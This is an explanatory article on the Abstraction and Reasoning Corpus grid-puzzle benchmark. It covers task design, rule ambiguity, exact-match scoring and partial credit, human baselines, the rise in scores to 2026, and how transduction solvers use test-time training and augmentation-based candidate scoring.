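# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: how language models solve its puzzles, and whether different solvers solve the same ones for the same reasons

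## What an ARC task is and what it was built to test

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, published it with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as a test of general intelligence in machines. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without any training. AI systems mostly could not until 2024, but progress since then has been fast. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether AI systems can reuse the rules they find in ARC puzzles, describes the original corpus as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems now score close to the maximum.

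Many of those systems build on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some write out the answer grid directly, while others first write a small computer program and check it against the examples. Whether solving the same puzzles shows that two systems have understood the same things depends a good deal on how the puzzles work.

Two editions of the corpus share this format. ARC-AGI-1 is the original, which its makers later renamed to avoid confusion with other benchmarks called ARC. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor released in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs competitions on both.

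### The format

A single puzzle is called a task. It contains demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs without outputs. The solver has to infer the one rule that governs all of them from the demonstration pairs and apply it to the test input. "Solver" here means the complete system that answers, including the model, its prompts and the software around it. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks typically have two to five demonstration pairs. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested people on all 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, reports some tasks with only one pair and some with ten.

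The solver must build the output grid, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test that psychologists have long used, the test-taker instead picks the missing panel from a short list. A 3 by 3 grid in ten colours allows a billion answers, so random guessing will almost certainly fail.

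A task is stored as a short text file in which the digits 0 to 9 stand for colours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a tiny example, in which a 2 by 2 grid with one coloured cell turns entirely that colour, and notes that the choice of colour for each digit is arbitrary. A language model usually gets the digits rather than the coloured squares that people see on a screen.

Here is a made-up task in the same notation, small enough to check by eye:

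```
                   input      output

demonstration 1    4 4 2      4 4 4
                   1 4 2      4 4 4
                   4 7 4      4 4 4

demonstration 2    6 3 6      6 6 6
                   3 6 8      6 6 6
                   6 6 3      6 6 6

demonstration 3    2 2 5      2 2 2
                   2 5 9      2 2 2
                   5 2 2      2 2 2

test input         8 3 3      ? ? ?
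                   5 3 8      ? ? ?
                   3 1 3      ? ? ?
```

The task's author intended the rule "fill the grid with the most common colour". The first input has five 4s, the second five 6s, and the third five 2s. But in all three, the most common colour is also in the top-left corner, so "fill the grid with the colour of the top-left cell" fits just as well. The test input has five 3s and an 8 in the top-left corner, so the intended rule gives a grid of 3s and the corner rule gives a grid of 8s.

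A rule like the second one, which fits every demonstration pair but gives the wrong test output, is a false-positive rule. A solver can't detect the error from the demonstration pairs alone. If the test input had happened to have a 3 in the corner, the corner rule would have given the correct output, and nothing in the data would have shown that this was an accident. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that ARC-like datasets supply the correct outputs but not the rules behind them, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended logic.

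### Why Chollet wanted a test of learning

In 2019, Chollet criticised AI researchers for evaluating machines by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess, Go or recognising photographs. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill at any fixed task by giving it more built-in knowledge, which he calls "priors", or more training data. Programmers add built-in knowledge to a chess engine, for example, when they write opening theory and evaluation rules into it. With enough of either, a system can reach almost any level at its one task and still be unable to learn a simple new board game, so its score mostly reflects the knowledge and data it was given.

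So Chollet proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach the same level on the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less built-in knowledge and saw fewer examples is more intelligent. The definition also gives more credit when the test differs more from the examples. The paper measures this "generalisation difficulty" by comparing the shortest computer program that fits the training examples with the shortest one that solves the task at test time. The difficulty is the share of the second program that someone who already had the first would still need to write. If the share is near zero, the program that fits the examples already provides nearly all of the solution. In the made-up task, a programmer who has only the corner rule knows to fill the grid with one colour but still has to write the counting code.

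The paper sorts generalisation into levels. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind after seeing many examples from the same source, as a spam filter does with new mail. Broad generalisation means handling a whole family of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, without further help from them. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, across an open-ended range of domains. So far only living things show it. ARC is meant to test broad generalisation. Its rules are new each time, but they always act on small grids, and the solver always learns them from a few pairs.

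No test can do without prior knowledge altogether. ARC's solution is to limit it to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others call core knowledge, concepts that children have very early. (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, the report on that year's competition, put the usual age at under four.) The tasks draw on four kinds:

- Objects: a patch of touching cells holds together, persists when something covers part of it, and can push or stop another patch on contact.
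- Goals: the grids show no passage of time, but many tasks make most sense as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles to a target.
- Number: counting, comparing and sorting small quantities.
- Geometry and topology: lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside, connected and separate.

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) sorted 75 tasks from the public training set by the main kind of knowledge each one needs. They counted 31 under geometry and pattern, 20 under objects, 15 under number and 9 under goals. They used only tasks whose output is the same size as the input and chose them for variety, so the proportions are a rough guide to the corpus. No task requires facts about the world or the ability to read.

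I think the benchmark only partly matches the definition, because the definition is about efficiency and an ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved. The demonstration pairs limit what a solver can learn about one task, but the format doesn't limit how much the solver has practised on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2024* describes a dataset of 400,000 extra ARC-like tasks that entrants could use for training, which looks a lot like gaining skill from more data rather than from more efficient learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

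### A new rule every time, and tasks nobody has seen

If rules repeated from task to task, a developer could write them into the solver, or the solver could memorise them in training, and the score would again measure preparation. Chollet therefore wants tasks to be new to the developer as well as to the machine, because solving a task with a rule the developer anticipated shows the developer's intelligence, even if the machine has never encountered that rule.

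People wrote the tasks by hand for the same reason. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) compares ARC with earlier experiments on how people learn concepts, where researchers often generated the concepts from a fixed set of building blocks. Anyone who recovers those blocks can work out everything the test can contain. ARC's designers worked without such a set. For ARC-AGI-2, they also compared the candidate tasks to find pairs that a single program would probably solve, and removed the overlap.

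A task's uniqueness no longer protects it once the task is published, because developers can then study it and a language model's training text may include it along with its solution. Both editions therefore keep some of their tasks hidden.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
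| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers, and companies whose models take the test |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers |

The training set introduces the format and the core knowledge, and its tasks are mostly easier. Researchers use the public evaluation set to test their own systems. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their owners' computers. The organisers have to send the tasks to those computers, so they cannot be sure that the tasks stay secret. Competition entries are tested on the private set, on a machine with no internet connection.

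Teams can overfit even to the private set, whose tasks they never see. Four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gives a little information about which methods work on those tasks, so a team that keeps whatever raises its score will slowly fit its system to them.

Outside researchers mostly have to work with the public tasks. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used the 400 public evaluation tasks because researchers can't freely run local experiments on the semi-private test. They warn that their results may overstate how well their systems would do on hidden tasks. The same caution applies to task-by-task comparisons of solvers on public data, because two solvers may both solve a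 task only because it was in both models' training data.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

The first competition, in 2020, exposed a weakness in the original tasks. The best entry solved 20% of the private set, but when the organisers later pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by brute-force program search. In this method, a computer tries as many combinations of ready-made grid operations (rotate, crop, recolour and so on) as it has time for, until one turns all the demonstration inputs into their outputs. About half the hidden tasks might therefore be solvable with enough computing power and little abstraction.

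Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2*, states that the new edition removed the tasks that were susceptible to brute-force search. The benchmark's makers are more modest. They list a design goal to "minimize susceptibility" to brute force, which does not mean they eliminated it.

They did this mainly by combining rules. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the last one ended up, so the solver must place them in order. In some tasks, the rule depends on context. For example, shapes stack up at the left or right edge depending on the colour of their outline. Other tasks define symbols. In one, small rectangles with holes act as a key, and the solver must give each larger shape the colour of the rectangle with the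 same number of holes. The rectangles have this meaning only in that task. The grids are also larger on average and contain more objects. All of this lengthens the program that a search would have to find, and the number of candidate programs grows explosively with length.

Scores from the launch period do not show that the redesign hurt brute-force search more than other methods. As of May 2025, the 2020 winner, a pure search program, scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, also scored far lower on the new set, at 3% compared with 53%. Both ARC-AGI-2 scores are below 5%, the level under which Chollet and colleagues treat results as close to noise.

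ARC-AGI-2 also changed how tasks were tested on people. Only two people had tested ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks before release, and its public evaluation set was easier than its private one, so scores on the public set were a poor predictor of scores on the private set. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 members of the public in a conference room over three rounds and paid them for each task they solved. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test inputs within two tries. It then divided the remaining tasks so that average human accuracy on the three evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. Matching the sets by human difficulty is sensible, but it does not guarantee that they are equally hard for a machine.

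A third edition, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces, replaces the fixed demonstration pairs with interactive environments that a system must explore for itself.

### Can a few examples fix a rule?

A few demonstration pairs never determine a single rule, because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many. In the made-up task, "Fill the grid with the most common colour in the top row" is a third rule that fits all three demonstrations, and it even gives the right answer on the test input. One could therefore object that the demonstrations alone give no grounds for calling one continuation correct and another a mistake.

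The demonstrations in some real tasks also fit more than one rule. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) calls most ARC tasks unambiguous but shows one in which a red box turns blue when a blue line, once extended, meets it. The demonstrations leave open whether the line must pass through the box or need only touch it. Moghe and Chin analyse a subtler case from the public evaluation set, in which the solver has to add a border around a pair of nested shapes. One rule sets the border's thickness to the inner shape's width if that shape is a square, and to one less than its shorter side if it is a rectangle. Another sets it to the larger of the gap between the shapes and the difference between the digits that code for their colours, with a special case for inner shapes of a single cell. The rules agree on all five demonstration pairs, but on the test input the first gives 4, which is correct, and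 the second gives 5. In one of their systems, a language model made five separate attempts to write the program and arrived at the second rule each time.

The usual reply is that people largely agree on the simplest rule, and that this is the intended one. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, 65% of the 40 tasks were each solved by at least 80% of participants. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), people wrote instructions from which others had to solve the task using language alone. This succeeded for 88% of tasks, which suggests that the rules for those tasks are not peculiar to their author.

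But it is less complete than those figures suggest. Johnson's participants had three tries, with feedback after each, and feedback lets people drop a false-positive rule and look for another, so first tries are better evidence. In the larger of two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, with 220 people, the share who were right first time was about 74% on the median task and only 12% on the hardest. Some of the misses were slips, but many were not, since people often submitted the same wrong grid. On one pattern-completion task, 54 people drew the correct output, but three wrong outputs were together more common.

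Nor did any of these studies test whether people prefer the *simplest* rule. Chollet cautioned in 2019 that choosing the shortest program that fits the demonstrations should not be expected to work well on the test input. In the made-up task, for example, reading the top-left cell takes less code in most programming languages than counting colours, so a solver that strictly preferred short programs would get it wrong. In the border task, both rules need a special case and neither is clearly simpler. The wrong rule stands out because it subtracts colours, which a person looking at red and green squares would be unlikely to think of, though a language model reading 3s and 8s easily might. The reply is stronger if it appeals to rules that come naturally to people with ordinary core knowledge, and simplicity is only part of what makes a rule natural.

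Task authors can also reduce this ambiguity themselves. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, looks for plausible rival rules and adds or changes demonstration pairs until the rivals fail. Where several rules still fit, it uses the "human-aligned" one. In the made-up task, one more demonstration pair, with the most common colour anywhere but the corner, would rule out the corner rule, though the top-row rule might well still fit.

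## How answers are scored and what a score means

Every cell must match, so a 30 by 30 grid with 899 of its 900 cells right scores no higher than a blank one. According to ARC Prize's guide, some teams also track the percentage of correct cells. This percentage can mislead. If a task recolours a 12-cell object on a 20 by 20 grid, a solver that returns the input unchanged gets 97% of the cells right without having found any rule.

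Exact matching also scores a slip in writing out the grid the same as a failure to understand the task. LeGris and colleagues found that the test outputs in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set have 235 cells on average. Suppose a solver knows the rule and gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It will get every cell right in a grid of that size only 79% of the time (0.999 to the power 235), and in a 30 by 30 grid only 41% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. A solver that runs a correct program avoids the slips that can occur when writing an answer cell by cell.

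### Two attempts

A solver may submit two answers for each test input, and it gets credit if either is correct. Chollet's 2019 proposal and the early competitions allowed three. The LessWrong forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes ARC Prize's explanation that it allows a second answer because some tasks are ambiguous by design and take two guesses to settle. The second guess also covers ambiguities and mistakes that the task's author overlooked.

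In the made-up task about the most common colour, a solver could submit one grid of 3s and one grid of 8s and get full credit without knowing whether the intended rule or the corner rule was right. Success on a task therefore shows only that the correct grid was among the solver's two best candidates, not that it preferred that grid to the other.

A second attempt helps some solvers more than others. In the comparison by LeGris and colleagues, it raised people's average accuracy on the evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a simple prompt, gained only 1.4 points, from 19.3% to 20.7%, on a subset of 150 tasks. People had an advantage because they learned that their first answer was wrong before they tried again, whereas a competition entry submits both answers at once.

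### Tasks with several test inputs

Most tasks have one test input, but some have more. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one, 29% had two, and nearly all the rest had three. A solver can get one of a task's test inputs right and another wrong, and the official description doesn't make clear how that is scored. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page describes a score of 1 or 0 "for that task" but then an average over "all task test outputs", so a task with two test inputs could count once or twice.

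The published scores point to an answer. They fit a system in which every task has equal weight and earns the fraction of its test inputs that the solver got right. ARC Prize's *Results* page, for instance, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A solver gets that score if it solves 98 tasks completely, gets one of two test inputs right on another task, and fails the last one:

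| Tasks | Credit for each | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 98 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **98.5** |

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 90.7%. This fits 90⅔ credits, which requires at least one task with three test inputs. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winning scores in the offline competition on ARC-AGI-2 as 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. By the same arithmetic, these come to 28⅚ and 109½ credits on 120 tasks. If every test output counted equally instead, a private set averaging two or fewer test inputs per task could not produce both scores.

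Partial credit makes it harder to compare which tasks different solvers solved. On 100 tasks, a score of 98.5% could come from 98 complete solutions and one half solution, or from 97 complete solutions and three halves. Anyone listing the solved tasks must therefore decide whether to include half-solved ones. When Chollet and colleagues tested people, they counted a solution as fully correct only if the person got every test input right.

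### A right answer somewhere among many

Many solvers generate far more than two candidates and then choose which to submit. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had the language model GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 programs per task. His system ran each program on the demonstration pairs, then took a majority vote among the outputs of those that did best. A system like this can generate the correct grid but not submit it, because other grids got more votes.

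Accuracy within the allowed attempts should be kept separate from the share of tasks where a correct answer appears anywhere among the samples. The second figure can only rise as the solver draws more samples. If each sample independently has a 5% chance of being right, two attempts succeed about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²), but a hundred samples include a correct answer more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). In the made-up task, where every output is a single colour, guessing each of the ten colours once is certain to include the right answer. The second figure therefore shows how much a solver could gain from choosing better among its samples, but it can be high even if the solver cannot identify the correct one.

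The 49% that the organisers got by pooling all the entries to the 2020 competition is a figure of this kind, because nobody could have known in advance which entry to trust on each task.

### How much of a difference is chance

An evaluation set is a small sample of all the ARC tasks that people could write, so a solver might score a little higher or lower on another sample of equal difficulty. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks.

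| Score | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 120 | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 100 | 5 points |

The solver's long-run accuracy will usually lie within two standard errors of its score. A score of 50% on 100 tasks is thus compatible with anything from about 40% to 60%. (The formula becomes unreliable very close to 0% or 100%, where the error can't be symmetric.)

Two solvers can be compared more precisely when they have answered the same tasks, because only the tasks on which they differ matter. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 93.8%, a gap of two and a half credits. Suppose the gap comes from three tasks, all favouring GPT-6.2. If the models were equally good, three tasks on which they differed would all favour the same model one time in four. If the models differ on more tasks, some favouring each model, the evidence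 for a real difference is even weaker.

Language models can also answer the same task differently from one run to the next. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the published scores include this variation. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, when a model doesn't produce a complete set of outputs, the missing tasks count as wrong.

### Which tasks, and at what cost

The same solver can score differently on the public, semi-private and private sets, so a score on one set can't be substituted for a score on another. When the organisers set up the semi-private set in 2024, they ran some older systems on it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the winner of the 2020 competition solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% of the public tasks and 14% of the semi-private ones.

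ARC Prize suggested four possible reasons for the drop in scores: small samples, published solutions in the models' training data, systems tuned to the public tasks, and a real difference in difficulty. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 2020 winner's drop of 22 points, which is nearly five times its standard error. Training data is also an unlikely explanation, because the winner was a search program that had not learned from internet text, so tuning and difficulty remain. Greenblatt's system, however, scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one, although with only 100 semi-private tasks, chance could easily hide a gap of several points.

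ARC Prize now accepts an outside team's score only if its public and semi-private results differ by no more than ten points on ARC-AGI-1, or three on ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are better matched. Three points is a strict limit for sets of 120 tasks. If a solver's true accuracy is 50% on both sets, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the scores would differ by more than three points over half the time by chance alone. Matching the sets by difficulty reduces this error, but probably not by enough to solve the problem.

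The semi-private tasks also become less secret with every commercial model that takes the test. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the data and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, the hidden tasks may have leaked. This check is less useful now that the best models score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-1, because the gap has to shrink near the top of the scale even if nothing has leaked.

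The leaderboard names are somewhat confusing. On Kaggle, the website that hosts the competitions, the "public leaderboard" shows scores on the semi-private tasks while a contest is running, and the private tasks decide the final ranking. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which is therefore a score on hidden tasks.

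The test conditions also differ. Commercial models on ARC Prize's own leaderboard get the task and return a grid, by default without tools for running code. Frieder's system had no internet access and had to finish within twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, but its agents could write programs and test them.

Two scores may also not be comparable because the systems used different amounts of computation. A system that searches through candidate programs can nearly always raise its score by searching longer. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score reflects both a method and the amount of computation it was given. They estimate that Greenblatt's approach would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it generated and checked about 100 million programs per task.

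The clearest case of a score rising with spending is a preview version of OpenAI's o3, tested in late 2024. It scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. ARC Prize now limits a run to $10,000, or $100 per task on a set of 100, which would rule out both settings.

The leaderboard plots each score against cost per task. This is an imperfect measure of efficiency because ARC Prize uses the retail prices that companies charge, so a company that halves its prices appears to double its efficiency without any change in the computation. The cost differences are often still large enough to be informative. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading commercial model, scored 37.6% at $2.20.

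### How well people do

Published figures for human accuracy range from about 50% to 100%, mostly because they measure different things. For ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, LeGris and colleagues recruited 946 people online and gave each five random tasks, so that about ten people tried each task. Average accuracy was 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the participants left before finishing. Counting their remaining tasks as failures would lower the two-attempt average to 52.4%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 65.4%. Participants answered only the first test input of each task, which made the tasks slightly easier. They earned $10 for about half an hour's work, with a possible $1 bonus, so they had little reason to persist with a hard task.

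The same study gives a "best" human result of 97.8% within two attempts. This is the share of tasks that at least one of the ten or so participants solved, and no individual achieved it. It is like counting a model as correct if any of its many samples is right. If only 30% of people can solve a task, a random group of ten still has a 97% chance of including someone who can (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Only two individual results are close to that level. The two people who tested ARC-AGI-1's private tasks before release scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues do not describe how they chose these testers, who were probably not typical.

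For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) announced that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, and its leaderboard lists the human panel at 100%. That score also pools the panel's results. People succeeded in 62% of all 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs, many of which came from tasks that the organisers later dropped. On the remaining tasks, they succeeded in 66% of attempts, or 75% when averaged by task.

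Even these numbers may overstate how well people do on the evaluation tasks, because the organisers put the easier tasks in the training set. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* uses a chart in the technical report to estimate that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private task solved it, or 53% at most. However, the organisers counted looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. The post also points out that they paid $5 per solved task in a session of fixed length, so the best way to earn money was to skip anything that looked hard. People who tried to solve every task would probably have done better.

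The post considers two explanations for such a low average. Either the tasks are well defined but need an insight that many people miss, or a good number of them have several equally valid answers. The second would be a problem for the benchmark, because even a perfect solver would have to guess. Recent machine scores are evidence against the second explanation. Two attempts are enough for a task with two valid answers, but a perfect solver would still fail a task with three valid answers a third of the time. If such tasks were common, no solver could score above 90%, yet systems have now done so on both hidden sets. The post predicted that no score would exceed 95%, and GPT-6.2 has since reached 95.8%.

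### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Progress was slow for four years and then very fast.

| Date | Solver | Benchmark | Set | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, a search program | ARC-AGI-1 | Private | 20% | Chollet and colleagues |
| 2023 | MindsAI, a competition team | ARC-AGI-1 | Private | 33% | Chollet and colleagues |
| November 2024 | MindsAI | ARC-AGI-1 | Private | 55.5% | Chollet and colleagues |
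| December 2024 | o3 preview, at its most expensive setting | ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 88% | Chollet and colleagues |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and others | ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 98.5% | ARC Prize |
| May 2025 | o3, as released | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 3% | Chollet and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | Private | 24.03% | Faisal |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
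| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | Private | 91.25% | Faisal |

The jump in the offline competition, from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, is far too large to be sampling error. It is also hard to attribute to leaked tasks, because entrants never see the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had the top score in 2026, and three other teams also passed the organisers' 85% target. Frieder, whose system builds on a freely available language model, attributes its result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single technique.

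There is little left to measure on ARC-AGI-1, where ten entries on the results page, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share a score of 98.5%. Each is one and a half credits short of a perfect score, but they may not have missed the same tasks.

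## Solvers that predict the output grid directly

The simplest way for a language model to answer an ARC task is to read it and write the output grid without stating a rule. Researchers call this transduction. The alternative, induction, is to find an explicit rule, usually a program, and apply it to the test input. The entries that took first prize in the 2024 and 2025 competitions relied mainly on transduction. Leading commercial models also return a grid, but they first reason in text and may state a rule as they do, so they fit the category only loosely.

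### From grid to string

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short units of text, so the grid first has to become a string. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, used one token per cell and a newline between rows. The made-up task about the most common colour would look like this, with a slash for each newline:

```
input 4 4 2 / 1 4 2 / 4 7 4    output 4 4 4 / 4 4 4 / 4 4 4
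input 6 3 6 / 3 6 8 / 6 6 3    output 6 6 6 / 6 6 6 / 6 6 6
input 2 2 5 / 2 5 9 / 5 2 2    output 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 / 2 2 2
input 8 3 3 / 5 3 8 / 3 1 3    output
```

To continue the string, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The solver picks one token and adds it to the string, and the model predicts again from the longer string. The newlines among the added tokens determine the height and width of the output grid.

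Most language models would tokenize some of these rows differently, because their vocabularies include single tokens for runs of two or three digits. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, prevented this by cutting their model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64. They had won first prize in the 2024 competition as "the ARChitects".

For training, write D for the demonstration pairs, x for the test input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the cells of the correct output, in reading order. The model's probability for the whole grid is a product of its probabilities for the cells:

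P(y | D, x) = P(y₁ | D, x) × P(y₂ | D, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | D, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct grids as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(y | D, x) over many tasks with known answers. The objective doesn't include rules, so any internal computation that produces the right grids satisfies it equally well.

Writing a grid as a string obscures part of its layout. A cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, but the distance to the cell below depends on the grid's width. It is 31 tokens in a grid 30 cells wide and 4 tokens in a grid 3 cells wide. In their account of the following year's competition, the ARChitects (2025) reported that their model had particular trouble with diagonal lines.

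The blogger mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026), measured how much layout matters to a small network trained from scratch. The network normally receives each cell's position in three dimensions. When it received one-dimensional positions instead, as in an ordinary string, its score on the public evaluation set fell from 44% to 24%. A large pretrained model seems to depend less on layout. Franzen and colleagues used one that read plain strings, and their system scored 71.6% on the same set.

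Writing the cells in order causes a different problem. In the made-up task, the first output cell settles the whole answer. Suppose the model gives 8, the wrong colour, a probability of 0.6 there and 3 a probability of 0.4. If it writes the 8, eight more 8s are almost certain to follow, because every output so far has been a single colour. The wrong grid therefore has a probability of nearly 0.6. Franzen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness. The model cannot correct an early cell, and later cells build on the error, so it can produce a wrong grid with high confidence.

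For 2025, the ARChitects switched to a model that starts with every output cell masked and fills them all in together, so a second model has to predict the size of the grid first. The solver then feeds the model's guess back to it several times for revision. The model also receives each cell's two-dimensional position. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, the system came second with 16.53% on ARC-AGI-2's private set.

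### Training on the task itself

A model that only reads the demonstration pairs uses the same weights for every task. Test-time training changes some of the weights for each task, using that task's own pairs as training data. Jack Cole of the MindsAI team had proposed it for ARC, and Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, worked out which parts of it matter. Their solver goes through four steps for each task:

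1. It takes one demonstration pair out and treats it as the test. The made-up task has three pairs, so this gives three practice problems with two demonstrations each. Changing the order of the demonstrations gives more.
2. It augments the practice problems by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all of a problem's grids in the same way, up to a limit of 250 examples per task.
3. It trains on these examples for two passes. The original weights stay fixed, and only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, changes.
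4. It predicts the real test output. The next task gets a new adapter.

The correct test output plays no part in this, so the solver isn't training on the answer.

Akyürek and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on 80 public evaluation tasks, using a small model with a billion weights:

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the held-out output, not on the demonstration outputs as well | 26 |
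| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Training on each pair alone, without the others as demonstrations | 18 |
| No augmentation | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The difference between 29 and 26 could easily be chance. The larger drops are more convincing, although the team also tuned its settings on these 80 tasks, which probably makes the full method look better than it is. Augmentation matters most, presumably because a model can memorise three or four practice problems without learning anything that helps with the test input. Training on isolated pairs also lowers performance a lot. It teaches the model to turn an input into an output without examples, whereas the test includes them.

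On all 400 public evaluation tasks, a larger model with 8 billion weights went from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of that rise may have come from a vote among predictions for rotated and reflected versions of each task, which the final system also used. Li and colleagues separated two similar effects in their own transductive solver:

| Version | Score on the public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 29.1% |
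| Reranking candidates across augmentations | 35.3% |
| Test-time training | 39.3% |
| Both | 43.0% |

Test-time training added ten points on its own but slightly under eight when reranking was already in use, so the two evidently fix some of the same errors.

### Scoring a candidate from many sides

Rotating a task's grids by 90 degrees doesn't change the underlying puzzle, but it changes much of the text that encodes them. Cells that were one above the other become neighbours in the text, and the model writes a different corner first. The model's predictions often change as a result, and Franzen and colleagues use these disagreements to choose between candidate grids.

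Their solver first makes 16 versions of the task. A square has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), and the solver uses each one twice, with random recolourings and a random order of demonstrations. In each version it searches for every output grid to which the model gives a probability above 9%. It builds each grid cell by cell and abandons it as soon as the running product of probabilities falls below that threshold. Since the probabilities of all grids add up to 1, at most eleven can pass in each version. The solver then restores the surviving grids to their original orientation and colours and merges duplicates.

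Next, it converts each candidate into 16 fresh versions of the task, gets the model's probability for it in each, and multiplies the results. Here is a made-up case with three versions:

| Candidate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grid | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Right grid | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The wrong grid has the higher average, but one very low probability makes its product lower. Choosing by the product scored 71.6% on the public evaluation set, compared with 66.6% for the average and 63.5% for the highest single probability.

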